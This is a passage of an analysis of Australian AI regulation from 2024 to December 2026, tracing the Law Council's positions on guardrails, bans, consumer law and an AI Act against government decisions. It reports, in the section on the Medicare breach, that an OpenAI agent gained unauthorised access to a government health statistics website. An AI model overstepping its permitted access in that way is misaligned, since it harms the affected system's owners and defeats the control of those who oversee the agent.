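The Australian Information Industry Association asked whether a use had to meet one, several or all of the principles to be high-risk. The bank would be covered if meeting principle (c) were enough, but might not be if it also had to meet principle (b). The department wanted organisations to consider the principles "as a whole", which suggests weighing them together rather than counting how many are met. The association preferred a test of "clear and imminent threat of harm". That could exclude most lending decisions, even though the department considered access to finance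 relevant.

### The Human Technology Institute's risk matrix

The Human Technology Institute proposed a matrix that would make the weighing of risk factors explicit. The setting would be one factor, so a tool's use in credit decisions would suggest high risk but not prove it. Other factors would include effects on human rights, health, safety, finances and groups, the likelihood of harm, and any human oversight. The institute wanted to base the assessment on international human rights law, because courts and other bodies have spent decades defining the harms it covers.

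The matrix addresses the association's question about one principle or several, but it has no weights or cut-off score, so two banks with the same model could complete it honestly and reach different answers. The institute's proposal for outside review would help more. A developer or deployer could ask a regulator or another independent authority to check its assessment, and the law could require this in some settings, such as weapons.

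The institute would also count public benefits, which is harder to justify. Faster approvals may help thousands of borrowers, but they do not reduce the harm to someone wrongly refused a loan, so a useful system can still need testing.

### Banning some uses

The department also asked whether the government should ban some uses outright. The Law Society of New South Wales saw merit in banning practices whose risks nobody can mitigate, or which would cause unacceptable and irreparable harm. It suggested making the bans through subordinate legislation (rules made under an Act) so that the government could respond as AI changed. It wanted each ban to define the practice precisely and explain why the risk was unacceptable.

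The society referred the Law Council to eight practices that the EU prohibits. They include social scoring, subliminal manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. It thought some of the EU's terms were open to interpretation, such as "untargeted" in the ban on untargeted collection of online images for facial recognition databases.

Precise bans are easier to follow but also easier to design around. Putting bans in subordinate legislation would partly make up for this, because the government could close a gap without a new Act, but a later government could also lift a ban more easily.

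The Human Technology Institute similarly proposed that a minister could prohibit a technology that unjustifiably restricted human rights. Its example was facial recognition that is claimed to detect people's emotions or sexual orientation, where an organisation uses the results to make important decisions about them. The University of Sydney wanted the law to include a banned category even if it was empty at first, so that the government could add new uses quickly.

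The Australian Information Industry Association accepted a short "blacklist" but also described its entries as examples of high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether it wanted to ban these uses or apply the guardrails to them. Its entry on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools covers only "strictly punitive purposes", so an employer could still monitor the mood of its staff for other reasons, which the EU generally forbids.

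If the government keeps the list of bans short, the New South Wales proposal is compatible with the Law Council's 2023 advice, which was wary of bans on most uses.

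## What happened to the proposal, and what the Law Council said next

The government had not legislated the guardrails by December 2026. It had set them aside in December 2025 and relied on existing laws instead. In November 2026 it announced a different, narrower set of binding rules after an AI agent gained access to a government health website without permission.

### The consumer-law review of November 2024

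In October 2024, soon after the guardrails consultation closed, the Treasury asked whether the Australian Consumer Law was adequate for AI. This law bans misleading conduct, regulates unsafe products and gives customers remedies for faulty goods and services. The Law Council replied on 20 November and questioned the basis of the review. The Treasury had assumed that the government would regulate AI through existing laws, although the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had only just consulted the public on whether it should.

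The assumption was compatible with the Law Council's preference for Option 2, which also relies on amending existing laws. The Law Council objected mainly to the order in which the government was making decisions.

The Law Council said Parliament should add provisions about AI to consumer law only in response to an identified harm that neither the current law nor a planned ban on unfair trading practices could address. It wanted consumer law to deal only with harm to consumers, and thought other statutes were better suited to misinformation, discrimination and bias. It also warned that companies might exploit any gaps left by narrow reforms.

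The Law Council saw no clear evidence that consumer law, amended if necessary, could not deal with AI. Regulators had already used the law's ban on misleading conduct to pursue companies with misleading algorithms, including the hotel comparison site Trivago. A customer with a faulty AI product also needed to deal only with its supplier, not with every company that had worked on the hardware and software.

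Other parts of the law fit AI less well. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a safety defect did not exist when it supplied the product. That is reasonable for a product that stays the same after sale, such as a kettle, but a developer may change an AI product many times after selling it. The Law Council raised this problem but partly answered it by noting that the current law already dealt effectively with online games that companies keep updating. It also accepted that opaque systems make it harder to prove what went wrong, but suggested that regulators might find code easier to examine than human decisions.

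The Law Council's members disagreed about whether consumer law needed to change for AI. Some said it was already poorly suited to AI and would stay that way unless amended. Others expected it to work for AI, as it had for earlier complex technologies. The Business Law Section's Competition and Consumer Committee took the second view and thought that consumers who struggled to use the law needed education. These disagreements probably help explain why the Law Council asked for so little.

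The Law Council can support guardrails and still want to leave consumer law mostly alone, because consumer law mostly provides remedies after something has gone wrong, while the guardrails would require precautions. Leaving consumer law alone makes more sense if Parliament passes preventive rules elsewhere. The Law Council also complained to the Treasury that, without clear rules on responsible use, industries were largely following their own voluntary policies.

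Later that month, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence rejected the Law Council's advice on an AI Act and recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI, in line with Option 3. The committee wanted to define high-risk AI through principles supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses, much as the Law Society of New South Wales had suggested to the Law Council. But the committee also wanted the list to include general-purpose models, such as large language models.

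### The Productivity Commission proposes a pause

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had finished checking where existing laws fell short. It said AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. The recommendation appeared in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the interim report of an inquiry into how data and technology could raise productivity.

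The Law Council answered on 29 September. The Law Society of New South Wales had again written to it beforehand, and its letter, *Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), covered AI regulation and copyright, among other things. The pause was the only one of the Commission's seven draft recommendations that the Law Council opposed outright, according to its own summary, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The Law Council pointed to the pace of technological change and the "economy-wide embrace of AI". It wanted the government to keep working on mandatory guardrails "as a priority", in consultation with experts from different disciplines.

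The Law Council supported the Commission's other two recommendations on AI. It agreed that the government should complete the gap analysis, and wanted technology-neutral solutions to any gaps. It also agreed that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. It repeated that Parliament should expand current legislation and pass targeted laws where necessary, instead of passing a comprehensive AI Act.

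These answers are hard to reconcile, because the Law Council called AI-specific regulation a last resort but wanted the guardrails, which are AI-specific regulation, as a priority. Option 2 could reconcile them, because a framework Act has no effect until other laws adopt it. Parliament could pass the common definitions and duties while the gap analysis continued, then apply them only where the analysis found a gap. The Law Council's summary did not make this argument or mention Option 2.

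The Commission's approach has a drawback too, because if the guardrails have to wait for every review, they will take as long as the slowest one. In the meantime, people remain exposed to gaps the department identified in 2024, such as the lack of duties on developers. The best argument for waiting is that guardrails introduced too early could duplicate existing duties. Businesses would pay for the duplication, and Parliament might be slow to remove it.

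The Law Council therefore kept its 2024 position on both guardrails and an AI Act, but expressed more urgency about the guardrails, which in 2024 it had said only "could be effective". Its objection to an AI Act also seems firmer, since the 2025 summary omits the qualifications "on balance" and "at this early stage", but this may mean little because summaries often leave qualifications out. The 2025 wording closely follows the element that the Law Council had dropped from its list for the Treasury in November 2024, so dropping it was probably not a change of policy.

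The Law Council also thought that training AI on copyrighted works raised new problems, but that Australia could probably solve them by refining its licensing rules, without major reform.

### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. It chose to rely on existing laws instead of the guardrails, and promised to update those laws and introduce targeted ones "where needed". Under the plan's safety section, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, every organisation that develops or uses AI is responsible for identifying and responding to harm.

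The plan is close to some of the advice from the Law Council, which had always wanted the government to start with existing laws. But it does less than even Option 1, which would have added the guardrails to those laws. Under the plan, a bank that uses AI to refuse home loans has to test its model for discrimination only if an existing law requires it. The department had called existing law "not fit for purpose" 15 months earlier.

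The Productivity Commission's final report is dated 10 December, eight days after the plan. The government had therefore moved toward the Commission's interim advice, and away from the Law Council's, before the inquiry ended.

The government did not table its response to the Senate committee until 1 April 2026, 16 months after the committee's final report. In it, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. The comparison suits a policy based on existing laws, because many laws and regulators deal with the effects of electricity. By then the National AI Plan had made an economy-wide AI Act unlikely, at least in the short term.

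### New standards, at first for data centres

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese returned to the idea of AI legislation on 15 July 2026, when he announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. They had little in common with the guardrails. As Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, described them, the standards would mostly regulate large data centres, which would have to:

- underwrite their own new power supply
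- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- use less power when the grid needs it
- be as water-efficient as possible.

The government expected to legislate the standards in early 2027. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would coordinate their design, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control, which suggests a bigger change to copyright than the Law Council had thought necessary.

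On 20 July a group of ministers set out priorities for protecting consumers from AI. The Attorney-General's Department described a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to design for safety and act early to prevent harm. The government would also consult on further privacy reform, work on AI safety in workplaces, and examine how consumer law could deal with risks such as retailers using surveillance to set prices. Fraser (2026), an academic who welcomed the renewed interest in AI governance, also lists a framework for the government's own use of automated decisions among the priorities.

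The Law Council had asked for that framework since 2023. More than two and a half years after the government agreed to consider one, it was still a priority but had not become law. In June 2026, LSJ reports, two committees of the Law Society of New South Wales contributed to the Law Council's submission to the federal privacy regulator, which was preparing guidance on how organisations should disclose automated decisions.

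### The Medicare breach and the November announcement

According to Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, both houses of Parliament voted on 20 August to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In September, OpenAI told the government that on 18 June one of its agents had broken into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach in an email to a generic public inbox, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*.

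The committee sent the Prime Minister its early advice on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). It also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give security agencies early access to those models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

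On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI, which government documents define as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability. The same day, the government released a rapid review of the breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

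So lists six standards. AI companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain frameworks for safety, security and governance
- adapt as the rules and the technology change.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce them with financial penalties, which the government had not yet specified. Xinhua reports that the government will create the regulator through legislation, but So describes it as already established.

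The breach raises doubts about the National AI Plan's reliance on existing laws. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The guardrails might not have helped much with OpenAI's slow disclosure either, because they would have required developers and deployers to report serious failures to each other rather than to the government.

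The joint committee issued its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee supported the planned regulator and wanted a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also recommended paying creators whose work trains AI models, and consulting staff before introducing AI at work. None of these recommendations had become law.

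### How the outcome compares with the Law Council's request

| The Law Council's position in 2024 | The situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails for high-risk and general-purpose AI | Not in law. The government plans mandatory standards for frontier AI companies. |
| Duties across the whole supply chain | The planned standards focus on the companies behind frontier models. |
| Framework legislation, applied through existing laws | The government plans direct duties and a new regulator, with separate reforms to privacy and consumer law. |
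| No comprehensive AI Act at this early stage | No such Act. The planned legislation covers frontier AI, data centres and copyright. |
| A framework flexible enough to change with technology | Companies would have to adapt to changing standards. |
| Comprehensive reform of automated decision-making | A framework for government decisions is a stated priority. |

The Law Council got the outcome it wanted on a comprehensive AI Act, but there is little reason to think its submission was responsible. Albanese and colleagues do not mention the Law Council in their July announcement, and the government presented the November safeguards as a response to the Medicare breach.

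The planned law is closer in form to Option 3 than to Option 2, because it would bind companies directly and have its own regulator. But it is much narrower than the Act the department described in 2024, and the Law Council had always accepted new laws aimed at particular problems, which could include a law about frontier models.

The Law Council has more reason to object to what the standards leave out. In 2023 it opposed rules that would bind only the largest providers. The government defines frontier AI by capability rather than company size, but few small companies build the most advanced models. A small developer could sell a badly tested recruitment tool without being subject to the new standards.

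The main weakness of Option 2 was that it might have covered an employer with a faulty recruitment tool but not the developer of the underlying model. The November standards would have the opposite weakness. They would cover the developer if its model were advanced enough, and would let outsiders assess the model, but they include no duty for the employer to monitor the tool, tell applicants about it or let them challenge the result.

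Other reforms may fill part of this gap. Parliament passed the privacy bill in late 2024, and its rules on disclosing automated decisions apply from 10 December 2026. A bank that refuses home loans automatically may therefore have to say so in general terms. But the planned framework for automated decisions covers only government, so it would not give the bank's customers a right to have a person reconsider a refusal.
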